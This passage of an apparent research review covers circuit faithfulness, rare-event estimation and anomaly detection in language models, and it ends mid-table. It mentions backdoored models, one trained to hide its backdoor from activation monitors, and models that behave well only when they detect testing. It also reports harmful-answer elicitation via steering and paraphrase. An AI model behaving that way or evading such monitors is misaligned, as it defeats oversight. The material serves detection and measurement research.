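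For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. On each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt and set everything outside it to its values on the corrupted prompt. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's:

D = Σₜ M(t) · ln[M(t) / C(t)]

Here M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token t. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the model.

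These pairs mix prompts more freely than the original datasets did. In the original IOI data, for example, the two prompts in a pair had the same place and object. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the original pairing:

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
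| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The authors defend free pairing on the grounds that Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. But some of the divergence seems to come from the corrupted prompts themselves. In eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them". That is a natural ending for a corrupted prompt such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The high mean also shows that, with free pairing, the IOI circuit diverges from the model on typical pairs as well as rare ones. (Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit with mean ablation, so the choice of ablation may contribute to the gap.)

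The original pairing is better evidence for the worst-case view. The mean for IOI is low, but the maximum is 15 times higher. If the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about e^−8.83, or 1 in 7,000. In all ten of the worst pairs listed for this test, the model correctly named the person receiving the object, and the circuit named the person giving it.

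Among freely paired IOI prompts, six of the ten worst pairs contained "kiss" or "necklace", which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. These ten pairs alone are weak evidence, since four of the six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four pairs in the list involve a basketball. However, kisses and necklaces also did especially badly when the researchers grouped the full million pairs by object. The researchers did not identify the components responsible.

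A circuit can also do well on a worst-case test. When ordinary and corrupted greater-than prompts were paired freely, the circuit's top prediction always matched the model's in the ten worst cases. These failures were easy to explain. The ordinary prompt had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

### How many samples a rare event needs

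The highest divergence found so far can only rise as researchers test more pairs, so it does not settle on a stable value. High percentiles do, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples are enough to bound them. To bound the p-th percentile, they draw n independent samples, sort them from lowest to highest, and take the value at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This value is at least as high as the true percentile with probability

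P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p)

For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 1,049 samples, the bound is the value at position 0.995 × 1,049 in ascending order, rounded up to 1,044. This is the sixth-highest value. It is too low only if five or fewer samples lie above the true 99th percentile. Each sample has a 1% chance of lying above it, so the expected number is about ten, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. The bound therefore holds with 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, the number of samples rises to 31,236.

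Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent samples. The authors suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile at the same margin.

A bound on the 99th percentile places no limit on the worst 1% of inputs. If a behaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 samples, or about three million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. A behaviour that rare could still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out.

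### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model shows some behaviour on a given distribution of inputs when the behaviour is too rare to measure by random sampling. They studied it in transformers with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. The behaviour was predicting one particular token, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536).

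One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the behaviour is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its new probability, each input that produces the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose only one input produces the behaviour, with p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1. In 1,000 samples it appears about 100 times, each time with weight 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, the true probability. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the behaviour more likely. One version adjusted each token position separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. The random walk did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

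The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often the behaviour occurs without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton's main version records the final activation on n ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. Suppose the target requires unusual values of both parts, and each unusual value occurs on one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, both values occur together on one input in 100 million. A sample of 10,000 inputs would probably not contain both together, but it could well contain each one separately, and recombining the parts would reveal the rare case. The estimate can be badly wrong if the parts are not independent.

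Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a given output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. For example, finding an input with a chosen SHA-256 hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives the probability of that output.

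*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates this ranking. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton had adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, using a measure that allows zeros. The importance sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

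Their own method also works with activations. It repeatedly discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, then copies the rest and varies them slightly. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The better method therefore depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

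Both papers deal with single tokens in very small models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) relies less on sampling. It calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network, and its advantage over random sampling grows as the event gets rarer. However, the networks have random weights, so the method has not yet handled the structure that training creates.

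### Rare answers to a single prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always output their top token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained for safety. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

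To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a steered copy of the model. They built the steering vector from the difference in means between unsafe and safe examples, added it to make harmful answers more common, and reweighted each answer by its probability under the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Averaging over examples therefore helped them measure rare harmful answers that would barely change an average over outputs.

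The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. A probability of 28% is easy to check with ordinary sampling, but 1 in 8 million is far too small to check with 10,000 samples. Ordinary sampling did confirm that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner.

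Importance sampling can fail when a model has several ways of producing the same behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose a model can reach a harmful answer by two routes, each with probability 10⁻⁵, so the true total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Steering raises the first route to 0.1 but lowers the second to 10⁻⁷. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss the second route, so the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second route appears once, its weight is 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁷ = 100, which adds 0.1 to the estimate and makes it thousands of times too high. A vector averaged over harmful examples could have this weakness if it mainly represents the most common route.

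Angell and colleagues reduce the danger by mixing the steered model with the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples only from the original model and, while the answers are still incomplete, moves more of the sampling budget to the most promising ones.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that a model will receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller test set. They give each prompt an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and convert it into a score:

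ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold ψ is roughly linear in ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 scores above −2 (an elicitation probability of 0.06%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (1.1%). Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 will score above −1 (6.6%) and one in 100,000 above −0.5 (19%). A release with 100,000 prompts should therefore include a prompt with a probability near 19%, even though the test contained none.

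Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a prompt would elicit one specific harmful sentence. They used a line through the ten highest scores in tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and its underestimates tended to be larger. So the mean and variance of scores on ordinary prompts were a poor guide to the extreme ones.

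An average is still the right quantity for some questions about risk. If a model answers each of n prompts once, the expected number of harmful answers is n times the mean elicitation probability. With 100,000 prompts at 1 in 100,000 each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though each prompt is very unlikely to elicit one. The mean is hard to estimate when a few rare prompts account for most of it, because a small test may contain none of them.

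The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones. Even if they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million causes a serious failure, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion later prompts will contain about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that when a test misses a rare kind, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

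Angell and colleagues got accurate forecasts with the same general approach, but on an easier test. They split their paraphrases at random into a test set and a later set, so most requests would have had versions in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that when a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method based on the common inputs can succeed. They therefore train the model to make its own worst cases easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large later set, forecast one from the other, and use the error as the training loss. A more predictable model is not necessarily safer. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training improved the forecasts but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A later version, which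 blocked any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk, reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

### Comparing one input with a trusted set

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model's internal computation on one input differs from its computation on a set of trusted inputs. If it does, researchers can inspect that input more closely. They do not need to know in advance what rare behaviour they are looking for, or to explain the computation.

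A simple detector uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the trusted activations. For a new activation x, it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. If x lies 3 units from μ, the distance is 6 in a direction where the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 in a direction where their standard deviation is 3. The detector therefore judges single inputs against both the average and the variance that the average leaves out.

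*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied this distance to the outputs of probes in "quirky" models, which answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when "Bob" does. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reported a broader test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It used several names for each character, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging prompts without "Alice". The trusted set contained only easy questions with names for the Alice character, and the detectors had to tell the two characters apart on hard questions with new names.

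On arithmetic, the best detector for each task had an AUROC of at least 0.976 in both Mistral and Llama. On sentiment, the best reached only 0.76 in Mistral and 0.74 in Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for the two characters. These figures are optimistic because they come from picking the best of many detectors and layers after seeing the results. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was never very accurate when the centroids of the two characters' activations were close together relative to the spread. In practice, then, these detectors had much the same weakness as a difference in means.

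*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares losses instead of activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that disturbs one should usually disturb the other, so their losses should be correlated. An input whose loss correlates weakly with those of the trusted inputs is suspicious.

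The tests used language models with backdoors. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while the new method reached 0.982. Another model had extra training to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. On that model, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000.

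For language models, the score is the input's mean correlation with all the trusted examples. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues got better results on average by calculating the mean correlation within each class and using the highest as the score. A model should process a normal picture of an aeroplane like other pictures of aeroplanes, but not necessarily like pictures of frogs. The result supports grouping examples before averaging, although here the groups were known in advance.

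The method did much worse on image models when the backdoor trigger appeared in only 0.1% of the training images. On a 0-to-1 measure of defence, where changing nothing scores 0.5, the best version that judges images one at a time scored 0.63, and the best existing defence scored 0.59. The method also takes more computation than comparing activations, and it needs trusted examples on which the model gives correct answers for normal reasons. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

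When anomalies are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies but also flags 1% of normal inputs. Among a million inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 9,999 normal inputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare the anomalies are.

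### Can any model meet a worst-case standard?

One objection is that worst-case standards cannot be met. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that no test can cover them all, and a long enough search may find a failure in any model or circuit, though some of those failures may not matter. Jones and colleagues, who favour forecasting, point out that optimising a prompt to cause a behaviour can find cases too rare ever to come up, and can also miss cases that do occur.

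Wu and Hilton accept that preventing every bad output is notoriously hard, and propose the "more modest goal" of estimating the probability of one. A developer can use such an estimate without finding the worst input. Training the model to lower the estimate could also help prevent failures. With importance sampling, this training amounts to the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them, but activation extrapolation could reduce failures that no search has found. The percentile bounds of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso are a similar compromise, because they give a limit that holds for a stated share of inputs instead of one based on the single worst input.

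Strict guarantees are also possible if the set of inputs is narrow enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every point z in a region Z:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in Z

Here f_G is the full model, and f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values. The region can consist of small balls around chosen inputs. A proof then covers infinitely many points, including the worst one in the balls, but not inputs outside them.

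These replies respond to the charge that the standard is unattainable by making it depend on a choice of inputs, but an attacker need not keep to those inputs. The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. For this case, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. The dangerous inputs might then be far rarer than one in a billion, the lowest probability in their experiments. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, because otherwise the estimate would mostly reflect harmless accidents.

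## Whether differences between examples are different mechanisms or noise

Measurements of a model's computation on two prompts almost always differ. The difference may be measurement error. It may also be real but incidental, because the model runs the same procedure on different content, such as two different names. Or the model may use different mechanisms for the two prompts. Averaging the difference away makes sense only in the first two cases.

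### Variation in exact effects

Most attribution scores are approximations, so their variation mixes the model's behaviour with the method's errors. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated the two by also measuring exact effects in GPT-2 small, on IOI and on the greater-than task. They patched every connection separately on every prompt, and divided the standard deviation of the resulting effects across prompts by the size of their mean:

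coefficient of variation = σ / |μ|

For exact effects, this ratio was often close to 0.5. For edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast approximation for connections, it was often above 1, meaning the standard deviation of a connection's scores exceeded their mean. EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their means had shrunk by an even larger proportion, so EAP does not simply add noise to the exact effects.

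Exact effects contain no approximation error, so their variation comes from the prompts and the model's response to them. But this variation doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism differs between prompts. If a connection has a mean effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its effects could cluster around 0.2, or they could be 0.1 on half of the prompts and 0.3 on the other half. Even in the second case, the connection might perform the same function on every prompt and have a larger effect on some.

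Researchers can also estimate the mean well when the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean. An error of this size matters when researchers use a cut-off to decide which connections belong to the circuit. If the cut-off is 0.200 and a connection's true mean is 0.205, a standard error of 0.01 will put its estimated mean below the cut-off in about 31% of samples. Many connections near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance.

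### Circuits from resampled and reworded data

Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how much whole circuits change. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from an existing one at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each dataset with EAP-IG and calculated the overlap of every pair, using the same measure as Rai and colleagues. The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80, or about 89 shared connections out of 100, with paraphrased prompts.

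The paraphrase test left out one task, subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations of task and model that have results for all three tests, the gap is wider:

| Task and model | Bootstrapped data | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
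| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At face value, these figures are more consistent with noise than with different mechanisms. Changing which prompts are in the dataset alters the circuit more than rewording them does, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording even though individual connections fluctuate.

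However, a mean over a bootstrapped dataset varies about as much as a mean over a new dataset of the same size, so new datasets should not have given much more consistent circuits. Something else probably differed between the tests, such as the number or kind of prompts. The circuits certainly differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuits from bootstrapped data disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for circuits from paraphrases.

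*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, attributes the variation between phrasings to the model, because different templates activated distinct circuits. Its more accurate version of EAP did reduce the variation between resampled datasets, which is consistent with much of that variation being estimation error. Both papers could be right about wording, because if every paraphrased dataset mixes many wordings, the averages over those datasets can look alike even when each wording has its own circuit.

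### Circuits from different settings

A circuit also depends on the settings of the method used to find it. Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task. The most typical of the seven circuits had 28 connections and came from summing the scores and using mean activations as replacements. Another setting, which took the median score and used replacements from corrupted prompts, gave a circuit of 10 connections. The overlap between the two circuits was only 0.086, but they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

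The two circuits have only 10 and 28 connections, and an overlap of 0.086 means that they share 3 of the 35 connections found in either one. Part of the difference is due to size, since the overlap would be only 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The choice of replacement also seems to matter less than the median does. When only the replacement changed, the circuit had 16 connections and an overlap of 0.571, which implies that all 16 were in the 28-connection circuit.

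A connection that matters on 40% of prompts and does nothing on the rest has a median effect of zero, but its summed effect can be large. The median and sum rules should therefore give different results if different prompts use different connections, but also if a few wildly wrong scores inflate the sum. A difference between the results isn't enough to favour either explanation.

The circuits are also concentrated in a small part of the model. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits for the greater-than task together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. The most common connection appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. Much of the variation between circuits is in which connections they include from this fairly small set.

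Méloux and colleagues note that the instability is consistent with non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data would single out one circuit, but that it could also come from small samples or approximation errors, which better methods could reduce. They recommend that future work separate the variation due to the estimator from the variation due to the model, and suggest that a large share due to the model would point to limits on how widely any one mechanism applies. That inference needs more evidence, because variation due to the model also includes differences in content and strength within a single mechanism.

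### How the size of the unit changes the answer

Whether two examples appear to use the same mechanism depends heavily on which units researchers count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared whole components with single MLP neurons on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They scored the units on 1,000 examples per task, kept the top 10% for each example, and defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

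They measured *reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also tested whether a circuit was specific to its task by removing it, measuring the fall in accuracy on that task, and subtracting the average fall on the same task caused by removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
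|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Components thus recur across examples without being specific to a task, while neurons are task-specific but rarely recur. Both can be true of the same computation. Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, and each prompt relies on a different random 100 of them. The block matters on every prompt, so its reuse is perfect. Each neuron matters on about 1% of prompts, far fewer than half, so neuron reuse is zero.

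Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and on addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of the 24 highest-scoring components were MLP blocks. Circuits for the other tasks averaged at least 20 MLP blocks each. A circuit that contains nearly every MLP block will recur across examples and tasks whatever happens inside the blocks, so high reuse of components is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

Low reuse of neurons is also weak evidence that a model uses many mechanisms, partly because the reuse scores depend on the method. In Li and Subramani's component circuits, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and with RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had an average overlap of 0.56.

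The other reason is that small units may carry content. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is uneven because the second test removed at least 1,000 features per example. Even if the conclusion is right, a model could use the same procedure to copy "Mary" with one set of features and "Frodo" with another.

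Some of the apparent variety also disappears when the unit is features instead of neurons. For addition in Gemma-2-2B, reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The few neurons that do recur are important. Across tasks and models, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. For IOI and Boolean logic, there was little or no difference.

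### Several circuits for the same prompts

Even a large difference between two circuits may not come from the examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for different circuits in GPT-2 small using the same IOI data. Its method optimises a set of connections to give the right answer when every other connection is set to zero, then searches again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each reached 100% accuracy. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either set, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

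Studies that compare circuits from two groups of examples therefore need a baseline, which is how much the circuits overlap when the search is repeated on a single group. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons across models and tasks often relied mainly on structural overlap, which alone doesn't show whether two circuits are different mechanisms or different descriptions of the same one.

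*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that the model contains many alternative mechanisms, all active during normal use, with no indispensable core. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set. This is a strict test for a core, because a connection that appears in 90% of searches has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 connections alone reached over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%.

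Searches that excluded the three connections failed to find an accurate circuit for IOI, but searches on only ABBA prompts or only BABA prompts found accurate circuits without them. The paper concludes that the connections look essential only because IOI pools the two name orders. A simpler possibility is that the single-order circuits rely on position. Within one name order, the answer is always in the same place, so a circuit can copy the name from there without working out which name occurs twice. Testing each circuit on the other order would show whether it uses this shortcut.

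One result also casts doubt on the claim that both large sets are active in normal use. When the researchers removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. The second set can do the task when everything else is zero, but its remaining connections did not keep the full model working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second set. Evidently, a search can find connections that can do a task without showing that the full model does the task that way.

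A stricter standard for success also leaves fewer alternative circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when it had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens.

The paper also proves a theorem about such alternatives. Suppose the effects of two sets of connections on the output differ by at most δ for any token, and each set stays within δ of the full model. If the model's top token leads the next by more than 2δ, both sets give the same top token as the full model. The theorem assumes that two such sets with little overlap exist. The argument for this assumption is that the number of possible sets grows so fast with model size that some should match.

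### Three mechanisms in entity binding

The best evidence for several mechanisms comes from experiments in which each proposed mechanism predicts a different answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes such an experiment for entity binding. An ordinary prompt might state that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then ask what Tim loves. The model could use Tim's position to retrieve the drink from the fourth clause (a *positional* mechanism). It could look for the clause that contains Tim (a *lexical* mechanism). Or it could follow a pointer, set up in an earlier step, to the word "tea" itself (a *reflexive* mechanism). All three give "tea", so this prompt cannot distinguish them.

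Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and which asks what Ann loves. They took the activation at its last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the first prompt. The predictions then differ:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer in the first prompt |
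|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | Tea |

The model might also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already contained that answer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the first prompt. Copying the activation from the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the activation apparently held a pointer that matched no word in the first prompt.

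With 20 clauses in Gemma-2-2B-it, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Answers in the middle depended mostly on the lexical mechanism if they came last in their clause, and on the reflexive one if they came first. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also fits the failures of transfer between list positions that Rai and colleagues found with a quite different method. Random errors would be unlikely to produce the same split.

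Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula. If the copied activation points to clauses i_P, i_L and i_R by position, word and pointer, the score of the answer in clause i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for clauses in the middle. Each bracket equals 1 for the matching clause and 0 for the others, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on that clause's position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities, the formula scored 0.95. A positional mechanism that always picks exactly one clause scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability. Position alone scored 0.76 on average with the bell curve, so part of that failure comes from assuming the positional mechanism is precise.

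The probabilities that the formula matches closely are each averaged over 150 interventions. If half of those runs gave "jam" with certainty and the other half gave "ale", the mean would be the same as if every run gave each word a probability of one half. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the mechanisms act together on one input or different mechanisms act on different inputs. There is some evidence that they act together. The lexical effect grew when its clause was close to the positional one and shrank when it was close to the reflexive one, which would be odd if only one mechanism were active in each run. The balance also shifts gradually with position, so sorting the prompts into separate groups would suit this case poorly.

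### Many heuristics in arithmetic

In arithmetic, examples differ because they use different components from a shared set. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B. For each operation, they averaged the effect of patching each neuron over many prompts and kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later layers. About 45% of an operation's important neurons were unique to it.

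Plotting each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers revealed simple patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or lay within some range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and no single neuron computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It would help explain why so few neurons recur across additions, since each sum fits a different combination of patterns. Averaging helped find the neurons, but the researchers could see their roles only by looking at individual prompts.

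They tested the idea by removing all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell more on prompts that fitted the heuristic than on prompts that did not. The average fall was 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further because several heuristics support each answer and some neurons fail to activate on prompts that fit their pattern.

A second test used the numbers in each prompt to predict which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The numbers in a prompt can therefore be used to predict which neurons the model needs to answer it, which would not be possible if the differences between prompts were only errors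 in the scores.

The account is less complete for the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics by patterns people can recognise, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

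Whether the bag of heuristics counts as one mechanism or thousands depends on the level of description. Every prompt uses the same general procedure, in which the contributions of the applicable heuristics add up, but few prompts use exactly the same neurons. An average over prompts can describe this procedure but can't identify the neurons behind a particular answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

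Suppose researchers suspect that a model handles prompts of types P and Q differently. They use half of the data to find part X, which seems important for P, and part Y, which seems important for Q. They then remove each part on new prompts of both types and measure the exact effects, without gradients. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the accuracy lost, illustrated here with invented numbers:

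| Explanation | X removed, type P | X removed, type Q | Y removed, type P | Y removed, type Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the original scores | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| One mechanism, more important for P | 30 points | 15 points | 30 points | 15 points |
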